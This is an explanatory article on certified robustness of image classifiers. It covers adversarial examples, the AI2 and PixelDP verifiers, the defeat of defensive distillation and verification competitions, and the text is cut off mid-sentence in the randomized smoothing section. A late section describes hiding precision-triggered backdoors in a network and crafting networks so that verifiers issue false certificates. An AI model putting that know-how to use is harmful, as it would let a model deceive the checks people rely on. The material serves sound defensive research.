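# Certified robustness at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy: AI2, PixelDP and the systematizations

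## Attacks and certificates as evidence of robustness

A neural network can classify an image correctly and then misclassify a copy, called an adversarial example, that differs by too little for a person to notice. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a network assign any label they chose to images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The problem matters most where somebody has a reason to subvert a classifier's decisions, such as when it flags malware or reads road signs for a self-driving car.

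A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, alters the network's prediction. Two papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy presented different ways to produce one. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) computes with whole sets of images at once. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2019) presents PixelDP, a system that adds random noise inside the network. Many other methods followed, and Li, Xie and Li (2020) classified and benchmarked them in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), which appeared at the same symposium in 2023.

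Certificates compete with an older and easier kind of evidence: attack the network as hard as possible and count the images that survive.

### Scores, norms and local robustness

A classifier takes an input x, here an image stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each label. The scores add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. If a digit classifier gives a smudged 7 scores of 0.55 for "7", 0.40 for "1" and 0.05 for the other digits combined, it predicts 7 with a lead of 0.15. To change the prediction, an attacker has to alter the pixels enough to remove that lead.

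Without a limit on the change, the task is trivial, since the attacker could swap in a picture of a 1. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation radius r, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure the change with a norm. Suppose the attacker changes a two-pixel image by raising the first pixel by 0.03 and lowering the second by 0.04. The 1-norm adds the absolute changes and gives 0.07. The 2-norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ∞-norm takes the largest absolute change, 0.04. If r is 0.06, this change is within the limit under the 2-norm and the ∞-norm but exceeds it under the 1-norm.

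The three measures differ much more on real images. An image of a handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the ∞-norm, 2.8 in the 2-norm and 78.4 in the 1-norm, so a radius is meaningful only if the norm is specified. Some papers also use a "0-norm", which counts the altered pixels. Lecuyer and colleagues give a sticker on a road sign as an example of an attack that is small in the 0-norm, since it changes only a few pixels, though by any amount. They give a shift in lighting as an example of an attack that makes small changes across the whole image.

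None of these norms captures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and some attacks don't fit any norm. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe resistance to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This condition is appealing because it is exact enough to measure and to prove things about.

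A certificate must prove local robustness, which means that every input within radius r of x gets the same label as x. Equivalently, the predicted label's score must be higher than every other label's score throughout that radius. The property is called local because it concerns a single input, and a network may be robust at one picture of a cat but not at another. Since nobody has a good definition of "every plausible image", researchers check the pictures in a test set and report the percentage that pass.

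Checking a network's robustness on even one image by trying every change an attacker could make is infeasible. In a modest example from Gehr and colleagues, an attacker may brighten 84 nearly white pixels in an image of an 8. At ordinary computer precision, this allows more than 10^1154 different images.

### Two bounds on the same number

An attack is a search through those possibilities for one that changes the prediction. Most attacks are guided by the network's gradients, which measure how fast the scores change as each pixel changes. If the search succeeds, it proves that the network is not robust on that image, since anyone can run the network on the altered copy and see the wrong label. A failed search shows very little, because there may still be an adversarial example that a better search would find. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense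 of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it requires showing that no attack can work.

Researchers want to know a network's true robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and on which it is locally robust. Accuracy under attack, the share still classified correctly after a particular attack on each image, is an upper bound on this quantity. Certified accuracy, the share both classified correctly and certified, is a lower bound, because a network may be robust at an image even if no one has proved it.

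Suppose a network is tested on 100 images at a fixed radius. A verifier (a program that looks for certificates) certifies 60 of the correctly classified images, and 75 images survive the best available attack. The network misclassified some of the other 25 before any attack, and adversarial examples were found for the rest. The 60 certified images must all be among the 75 survivors, because a valid certificate proves that no attack within the radius can succeed. True robust accuracy is therefore between 60% and 75%, and 15 images are undecided.

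A new attack or a sharper verifier can narrow the range without any change to the network. If an attack breaks 5 of the 15, the upper bound falls to 70%, and if a verifier certifies another 4, the lower bound rises to 64%. Comparing networks is risky until the range is narrow. A second network with 50 certified images and 80 that survive attack might be better or worse than the first. The range tends to be wide for networks trained without a verifier in mind, because most practical verifiers cannot certify much about them, as Li and colleagues report.

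### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier takes a network, an image and a radius, and returns "verified" or "not verified". It is sound if it never certifies an image for which an adversarial example exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust image. A program that always returns "not verified" is sound, and one that always returns "verified" is complete, so neither property alone makes a verifier useful. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms.

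"Verified" means the same thing from any sound verifier, but the meaning of "not verified" depends on whether the verifier is also complete. If it is, failing to certify an image proves that an adversarial example exists, so no image stays undecided. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used a sound and complete verifier to compute, for the first time, the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST classifiers under ∞-norm changes. The obstacle is running time, because exact verification is NP-complete and every known method can take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case.

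To save computation, most verifiers don't find the smallest lead that the correct label can have within the radius. They compute a number guaranteed to be no larger than that lead. If the number is above zero, so is the true lead, and the image is certified. But suppose the true smallest lead is 0.10 and the verifier's estimate is 0.15 too low. The estimate is then −0.05, and the verifier returns "not verified" for an image that is robust. This answer from an incomplete verifier therefore means either that an adversarial example exists or that the estimate was too loose, with no way to tell which. *NLP Verification* (2024), a paper on certifying language classifiers, uses the more accurate term "unknown".

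Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic certificate always holds if the verifier is sound, but a probabilistic one relies on random sampling and can be wrong. Li and colleagues define a probabilistic verifier as one that refuses to certify a non-robust image with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This probability is over the verifier's random draws, not the choice of image. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images would yield at most ten false certificates on average, which could inflate certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. All the probabilistic verifiers in their classification are incomplete, so a "not verified" result can have either of the two explanations given before, or it can come from an unlucky sample or one that is too small.

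All of this assumes that the verifier's code correctly implements the method that was proved sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides test problems for verifiers because an implementation can contain bugs even when the mathematics behind it is right. Attacks can also reveal such bugs. If an attack succeeded on any of the 60 certified images in the example above, the verifier would be wrong, though with a probabilistic certificate the error might be due to chance.

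### Defensive distillation

A paper presented at the symposium in 2016 is a good example of how far the upper bound can mislead. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed training two networks of the same design. The first learns from ordinary labels. The second learns from the first one's scores, which might rate a scrawl as mostly a 7 and partly a 1. A setting called the temperature flattens the scores during both rounds of training and returns to normal afterwards. The aim was to shrink the gradients that attackers follow.

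The defence did extremely well in the paper's own tests, which used 100 images from each of two collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Each image was attacked once for each of the nine wrong labels, with at most 112 of the values that make up the image altered. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It changed ordinary accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points and shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10^30.

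Carlini and Wagner presented their reply at the symposium in 2017. They rebuilt the defence on both datasets, at the temperature that Papernot and colleagues had found most effective, and confirmed that the earlier attacks failed against it. Their three new attacks, one each for the 0-norm, 2-norm and ∞-norm, all succeeded 100% of the time.

That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier result, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was, whereas Papernot and colleagues had set a limit. But the changes were small enough that this difference in scoring does not explain the defence's failure. To force a randomly chosen wrong label on a distilled MNIST network, the 0-norm attack altered 19 pixels on average, compared with 16 for an undefended network and the old limit of 112. In the 2-norm, distillation raised the average change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST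 and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore made attacks slightly harder on MNIST and somewhat more so on CIFAR-10, but by much less than the fall in attack success from 95.89% to 0.45% would suggest.

The discrepancy arose because distillation had made the numbers used to compute the final scores roughly a hundred times larger. The scores were then so extreme that the computer rounded their gradients to zero. Several of the earlier attacks stopped because they had no direction to move in, even though adversarial examples still existed.

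### After distillation

Many later defences also failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from a single 2018 conference and circumvented six completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more recent ones whose authors had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence. Adversarial training held up best among the uncertified methods. In the tests by Athalye and colleagues, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ∞-norm radius of 0.031.

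Adversarial training means attacking the network while it is still learning. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find, for each training image, the change within the radius that most increases the network's error. The outer problem is to adjust the network to make that worst-case error small. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a small enough error would amount to a certificate for the training images. In practice, a gradient search solves it only approximately, so a small error doesn't guarantee robustness even on those images.

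Mądry and colleagues looked for signs that their search came close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per collection, and the runs ended at very similar errors, with no outliers. That is better evidence than a single failed attack. The figure they reported for CIFAR-10, 46% under the strongest attacks they tried, is also close to the later 47%. They acknowledge, however, that the search could miss a much worse point.

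Adversarial training has improved a good deal since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveys 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with a standard battery of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an ∞-norm radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) keeps 75.28% accuracy under those attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. The 75.28% is still an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and the warning from Tramèr and colleagues applies to it, since they found that no single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Rando and colleagues regard even this small, well-defined problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

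Lecuyer and colleagues cite the defeat of distillation as one reason to seek an alternative to repeated rounds of defence and attack. Certified accuracy on a test set is usually lower than accuracy measured under attack, but a better attack cannot reduce it as long as the attacker keeps to the norm and radius that the proof covers.

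## AI2: proving robustness by computing with whole sets of inputs

AI2 runs the whole set of permitted changes to an image through the network in a single pass. Gehr and colleagues borrowed the idea from abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for proving that a program behaves correctly on every input without running it on each one.

AI2 first encloses all the perturbed images in a simple geometric shape. It then pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, and each layer produces a new shape that contains everything the layer could output. Finally, it checks whether every point of the last shape has the same highest-scoring label. If so, AI2 certifies the image, because the network's real outputs all lie in that shape.

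The last shape usually also contains points that no perturbed image can produce. These spurious points make AI2 incomplete, though still sound. How much it can prove depends largely on how tightly its shapes fit.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the choice of shape with four inputs (x1, x2): (0,1), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2). A layer maps them to y1 = 2·x1 − x2 and y2 = x2, which gives (−1,1), (1,1), (−1,3) and (2,2). Suppose the task is to prove that y1 is never below −2, which is true because its smallest value is −1.

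A box stores one range for each coordinate, here 0 to 2 for x1 and 1 to 3 for x2. The smallest y1 for any point in the box is −3, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 3, so the proof fails. The box includes this point, although it is not one of the four inputs, because a box doesn't store which values occur together.

A zonotope does keep some record of this. It is a centrally symmetric convex shape, written as a centre plus weighted error terms that each range over an interval. The paper's zonotope for the four points is

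x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2
x2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3

with e1, e2 and e3 each between −1 and 1. Setting all three to −1 gives the point (0,1), and other settings give the other three points. Because e1 appears in both lines, the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. Substituting these expressions into the layer gives

y1 = 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3
y2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3

The smallest possible y1 is now −0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −2, which is just enough for the proof.

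A polyhedron, described by a list of linear inequalities, can fit even more tightly. In this example, it is the quadrilateral whose corners are the four points.

| Shape | Whole-number input points inside | Range of y1 | Proves y1 ≥ −2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | −3 to 3 | No |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 to 2 | Yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 to 2 | Yes |

Tighter shapes take longer to compute with. Polyhedra needed several days on the smallest networks in the study, so Gehr and colleagues reported results only for boxes and zonotopes.

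### Splitting and rejoining at a ReLU

The layer above is affine: it computes weighted sums and adds constants. An affine layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope without adding spurious points. The same is true of the weighted sums in a convolutional layer, which AI2 rewrites as one large matrix. The ReLU, which follows in most layers and replaces every negative number with 0, is harder to handle because it bends the shape at zero, and the result is generally not a zonotope.

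AI2 handles this by cutting the shape in two, processing each piece separately and joining the results. In the example, it cuts at y1 = 0 by narrowing the range of e2. The zonotope with e2 between 0 and 1 covers every point where y1 is at least 0, and the one with e2 between −1 and 0 covers every point where y1 is negative. Both pieces extend slightly past the cut because the exact halves aren't zonotopes.

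The ReLU on y1 leaves the first piece unchanged. In the second piece it sets y1 to 0, which flattens the piece into a line segment from (0,1) to (0,3). AI2 must cover both results with one zonotope. Here the first piece already contains the segment, so it serves as the join. The ReLU on y2 changes nothing because y2 is at least 1 throughout.

To prove that the network always chooses label 2, AI2 has to show that y2 is never smaller than y1. (The paper counts a tie as label 2, and two of the four points do tie.) Subtracting one expression from the other gives

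y2 − y1 = 2 − e2 + e3

with e2 between 0 and 1 and e3 between −1 and 1. The smallest value is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which proves label 2. The proof works because e1 cancels. The separate ranges of the two outputs, −1 to 2 for y1 and 1 to 3 for y2, would have allowed a difference of −1.

AI2 can't use the same final zonotope to prove that y1 ≥ 0, even though a ReLU's output is never negative. The zonotope contains a point with y1 = −1, given by e1 = −1, e2 = 0 and e3 = 1. This point is spurious and was introduced by the imprecise cut, but AI2 can't distinguish it from outputs the network can produce.

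Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block of an image. AI2 also handles this step by cases, one for each number that might be the largest. Merging the cases is a major source of imprecision, so AI2 can also keep a set of zonotopes instead of merging them immediately. When the set exceeds a chosen limit, AI2 merges pairs whose centres are close together until the set is back within the limit.

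Soundness carries through the network layer by layer. Suppose the first shape contains every perturbed image, and the rule for the first layer always produces a shape containing that layer's output for every point it receives. The second shape then contains every real output of the first layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. It is therefore enough to prove that each basic operation (the affine map, the cut and the join) never loses a point. Spurious points also carry through, because each layer processes every point in the shape it receives.

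### Experiments with brightened images

Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on 20 networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They combined ten images from each dataset with six bounds between 0.001 and 0.085, giving 60 properties per dataset. At a bound of 0.085, the attacker may brighten each pixel that is already at 0.915 or above, independently of the others, to any value up to the maximum of 1. This region is much smaller than an ∞-norm ball of radius 0.085, in which every pixel can become brighter or darker. The percentages below are therefore not comparable with certified accuracy at an ∞-norm radius.

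The largest fully connected networks had nine layers of 200 neurons. On the MNIST version, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. On the CIFAR-10 version, it proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. On the MNIST convolutional network, it proved 80% of the properties at bounds of 0.025 and 0.045 with zonotopes and none with boxes. AI2 took up to 1.5 minutes per property on that network and up to an hour on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network. Gehr and colleagues say that no earlier sound verifier could handle convolutional networks.

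They also compared AI2 with Reluplex, then the leading complete verifier, which relies on a constraint solver. Each program had one hour per property. On networks of up to 600 neurons the two proved about the same number, although Reluplex crashed on some properties. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On the nine-layer network the score was 45 to none. (The figure of 45 doesn't quite fit the rest of the paper, which also reports that the sets beat single zonotopes at each of four bounds. That would require at least 47.)

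Reluplex disproved some properties of the nine-layer network and returned counterexamples, which AI2 can't do. AI2 found proofs much faster on larger networks, but Reluplex had the harder task of either proving or disproving each property. Without a time limit, Reluplex often took more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had already proved.

### Using AI2 to compare defences

Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to compare defences without relying on attacks. They tested the MNIST convolutional network and three retrained versions of it, searching for the largest bound at which AI2 could still prove robustness for each of 20 random images. The average was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 for a defence that adds a simulated one-step attack to the training objective, and 0.042 for one that draws its attacks from other networks. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues averaged 0.209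 and had the largest bound on all 20 images.

The one-step attack computes a direction in which an adversarial example is likely to lie and moves the image along it. For these figures, AI2 verified only the straight line from the image in that direction, so an adversarial example slightly to one side would not affect the result. An attack that changes direction as it goes would leave the line. The direction also differed between networks, so the four averages describe four different sets of lines.

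A second problem is that the verified bound depends on how easily AI2 can analyse a network as well as on how robust the network is. Testing many points along each line would have given an upper bound with little computation, but the paper reports no such test. The ranking agrees with the later attack results, in which adversarial training performed best, but the eightfold difference between 0.026 and 0.209 is not a reliable measure of how much more robust adversarial training made the network.

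Theory also suggests that a network can be robust without being easy to prove robust. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) discusses a theorem showing that networks simple enough for precise box analysis lose no fundamental expressive power. Two networks could therefore compute nearly the same function, but one could be much easier to certify.

### From AI2 to the verification competition

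DiffAI, which members of the AI2 team published in 2018, takes advantage of this. It runs abstract interpretation during training and adjusts the network so that the analysis succeeds more often.

DeepZ replaced AI2's slowest step. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, describe AI2's treatment of the ReLU as both costly and imprecise, largely because of the join. When a neuron's input x ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, DeepZ makes no cut. It encloses the bent line of the ReLU in a parallelogram, and the output becomes

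y = λ·x + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l))

Here e_new is a fresh error term between −1 and 1, and this choice of λ gives the parallelogram the smallest area. The new rule isn't always better. In the four-point example, where y1 ranges from −2 to 2, it gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The smallest value of y2 − y1 is then −0.5, so the proof of label 2 fails.

On real networks, however, DeepZ was faster and proved more than AI2. It verified 97% of the properties tested on an MNIST network with 88,500 neurons, in 133 seconds on average, at a full ∞-norm radius of 0.1. That network was trained with DiffAI, so both methods contributed to the result. On a smaller network with the same training, the share of properties verified fell from 97% at radius 0.1 to 37% at 0.3.

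*An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which combines polyhedra with intervals. DeepPoly restricts the polyhedra to one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound per neuron, which avoids the running times that ruled out general polyhedra in AI2.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, compares verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on problems from image classification to aircraft collision avoidance. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. It uses linear bounds on each neuron, as DeepPoly does. When these are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Unlike AI2, it does not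 join the cases again.

Zonotopes remain competitive. PyRAT, which relies on them, came third in 2026 with 1,813.6 points, compared with the winner's 2,344. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT also came third the year before, out of seven tools. CORA, another zonotope tool, fell from fourth in 2025 to sixth in 2026, when more tools competed. Vibecheck, which uses zonotopes alongside several other methods, came second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

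Verifiers still run out of time, as Reluplex did, but now on harder networks. One of the 2026 problem sets came from six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, including 14% of the images for the worst network.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic and networks that round

AI2's soundness theorem is about real numbers, but computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each operation. If a computer works out 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right at 32-bit precision, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 1. At 64-bit precision it gets 1. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network that people run.

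Rounding can cause errors in the verifier's own computation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example in which an earlier certifier rounded a tiny network's sensitivity to exactly 0, and so treated a highly non-robust network as perfectly stable. Computing with exact fractions fixes this. Rounding also occurs in the network itself, and a verifier that analyses an idealised network without rounding can't account for it, however precise the verifier's own computation is.

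Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited the second gap. They dimmed an image until a complete verifier could only just certify it, then searched nearby for a copy that the network misclassified when run. They found such pairs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which shows that the certificates were false, though only for images adjusted until the verifier could barely certify them.

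DeepZ's 2018 defence stores each coefficient of a zonotope as a small interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds further error to allow for additions done in a different order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough. They prove that such intervals always contain the exact output but can miss the deployed network's output, which depends on numerical precision and the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

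To test this, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in an MNIST network that change its predictions when it runs at a certain precision or adds in a certain order. In an environment that triggered the backdoor, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. DeepZ and DeepPoly each missed two of the four backdoors, and every other verifier in the study missed at least two. One of the two that DeepZ and DeepPoly missed relied on a mismatch between a 64-bit verifier and a 32-bit network, which a careful user could avoid. The other depended on an order of addition that none of the eight environments the study tested used. The attack also requires control over the network's weights. Szász and colleagues accept that bound-based verifiers can be sound if they follow a fixed precision and order of operations.

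*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how much this matters for an ordinary network. Murray attacked a certifier that works in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier bounds how fast one label's lead over another can change and multiplies that bound by the radius. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at 2-norm radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, Murray searched the certified test images and found none. Murray then added huge constants to one layer of the MNIST network and subtracted their effect in the next, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies rounding errors. The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier passed 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were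 false, and the same change on CIFAR-10 produced at least 370 false certificates. The danger is therefore greatest when the network comes from somebody who wants to deceive the verifier.

Allowing for rounding can greatly reduce certified accuracy. Murray ran a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors and made it account for most of the rounding in a 32-bit network. Its certified accuracy fell only from 97.09% to 96.73% on MNIST, but from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10. At 64-bit precision it lost nothing. With Murray's own method, which applies a single allowance for rounding to the final lead, certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 35.95% to 27.52%.

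Many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and CORA, still assume exact arithmetic, according to Murray. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers of VNN-COMP tightened their rules in 2026 and now run every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it earns its points, but the counterexample cannot count against another tool's proof.

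## PixelDP: certifying predictions by adding random noise

AI2 and its successors follow a set of images through every layer, which gets harder as networks grow. PixelDP instead adds random noise near the network's input, averages the scores over many runs, and limits how far a small change to the image can move those averages. The limit depends only on the noise and the few layers before it, so the rest of the network can have almost any size or design. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore certify predictions on ImageNet, which no earlier certified defence had done.

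### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to publish results from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The publisher randomizes the computation, so that the result would have been almost as likely if that person's record had been different. Formally, a randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

for any databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 10% chance with one database has a chance of about 9% to 11% with the other.

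PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The two inputs differ by at most r in a chosen norm, rather than in one record. The algorithm is the network with its noise, and the outputs are the scores for each label. PixelDP uses differential privacy to ensure that a small change to the image cannot change the distribution of the scores very much, rather than to keep the image secret. Other researchers use differential privacy during training to protect the people in the training data, but that does not by itself make predictions robust.

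### From privacy to a certificate

Let A_k(x) be the randomized score for label k on image x, and E(A_k(x)) its average over the noise. A score lies between 0 and 1, so its average equals the chance that it exceeds a threshold t, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Differential privacy bounds each of those chances and therefore bounds the average too. For any x′ within r of x,

E(A_k(x)) ≤ e^ε · E(A_k(x′)) + δ

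and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. An attacker wants to lower the score of the predicted label k and raise that of some other label i. The two versions of the bound limit both:

E(A_k(x′)) ≥ (E(A_k(x)) − δ) / e^ε
E(A_i(x′)) ≤ e^ε · E(A_i(x)) + δ

Label k must stay ahead if the lowest value it can reach is above the highest value that i can reach. Multiplying both sides by e^ε turns this into a test on the original image:

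E(A_k(x)) > e^(2ε) · E(A_i(x)) + (1 + e^ε) · δ

If the test holds for the runner-up, it holds for every other label, and the prediction is robust within r.

### The noise layer

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, of the layers before it, meaning the largest change in their output per unit of change in the image. If PixelDP adds the noise directly to the pixels, Δ is 1. If it adds the noise after a first layer that only computes weighted sums, Δ is a norm of that layer's weight matrix.

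Lecuyer and colleagues use two standard kinds of noise. Laplace noise with standard deviation √2·Δ·r/ε gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy. Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ))·Δ·r/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if ε is at most 1. Once the noise is fixed, doubling r doubles ε, so PixelDP can search for the largest radius at which an image still passes the test.

Later layers need no analysis because differential privacy has a property called post-processing. Any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm is also differentially private, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. The network therefore can't have connections that bypass the noise layer. Noise could be added deeper in the network, but the sensitivities of successive layers multiply, so the bound becomes looser with depth.

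Post-processing also makes it possible to protect a large network without redesigning it. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with a noise layer after its first convolution. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and briefly trained the classifier further to adjust it to the reconstructed images.

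PixelDP rescales the weights of the layers before the noise throughout training. Otherwise, those layers could learn to amplify the image until the noise hardly mattered, and the assumed sensitivity would be wrong. The noise also has to be present during training. Training without noise would still give valid certificates, but certified accuracy would be close to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose the average scores are 0.8 for the top label and 0.1 for the runner-up, and the noise is Laplace, so δ = 0. The test becomes 0.8 > e^(2ε) · 0.1, which holds for any ε below ln(8)/2, or about 1.04. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the sensitivity is 1, the certified radius in the 1-norm is εσ/√2, or up to about 0.74σ.

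Nobody can compute the exact averages for a large network, so PixelDP estimates them from repeated runs with fresh noise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the error. With n draws, K labels and confidence η, every estimate is within

√( ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n) )

of the true average with probability at least η. For 300 draws, 10 labels and 95% confidence, this is about 0.10. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.1, PixelDP has to assume that the true averages could be as close as 0.70 and 0.20. The largest ε falls to ln(3.5)/2, or about 0.63, and the radius to 0.44σ. Sampling error has cost 40% of the radius. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take 30,000 draws.

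Sampling error alone gives the certificate in this example up to a 5% chance of being wrong. This chance is separate from δ, which people often describe as the chance that a privacy guarantee fails. Because a score can't exceed 1, such failures can shift the average by at most δ, and the term (1 + e^ε)·δ already allows for that. With exact averages, the certificate would be deterministic even if δ were above zero.

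### What the experiments found

Lecuyer and colleagues built networks for several radii, which they call construction bounds. At the construction bound, the noise gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. A larger bound means more noise and lower accuracy on unaltered images:

| Construction bound | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.5% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
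| 0.1 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 28.2% | 11% |

All the bounds are in the 2-norm. The ImageNet network built for a bound of 0.1 had a certified accuracy of about 59% at radius 0.09. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 23 of its 255 levels, or spread a much fainter change over the whole image.

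The same network did far better against an actual attack. Lecuyer and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method on 1,000 images, averaging the gradients over 20 noise draws at each step to limit the effect of the randomness on the search. At a 2-norm of 0.5, the network kept more than 60% accuracy, compared with 11% for the undefended one. Its true robust accuracy at 0.5 is unknown, because ε cannot exceed 1 and the Gaussian rule therefore limits this network's certificates to a radius of about 0.14, even on an image with a perfect score.

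On CIFAR-10, PixelDP was roughly as accurate as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under 2-norm attacks of size up to about 1.2. This comparison favours PixelDP because the other network was trained against ∞-norm attacks. Under ∞-norm attacks of size 0.01, PixelDP's accuracy was 69%, eight points lower than the other network's. At size 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy fell to zero, while the other network's was 22%.

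A system that can decline to answer can also use certificates to act only on certified predictions, and a person could check the rest. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP certified its predictions for more than 60% of images at radius 0.05, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct.

PixelDP slows prediction much more than training. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certifying a prediction typically needed 300 draws of noise, which took 0.42 seconds per image instead of 0.01. Choosing a label without certifying it needed only 25 draws and took about three times as long as an ordinary prediction. Training took at most 1.5% longer per step, whereas adversarial training has to run an attack at every step.

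### Randomized smoothing and the exact radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noise but replaced the proof with one that doesn't involve differential privacy, so they renamed the method randomized smoothing. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often to noisy copies of the image. Lecuyer and colleagues had already found that voting on labels instead of averaging scores raised certified accuracy.

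The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Suppose the network gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. The attacker moves the image by a distance r, and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues ask which network, out of all those with the same share p, would lose the most votes for A. The answer is a network with a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the attacker's move. After the move, its share of votes for A is

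Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This share stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Since even the worst possible network keeps its label within that distance, so does the real one.

With more labels, if the top label has a vote share of p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified 2-norm radius is

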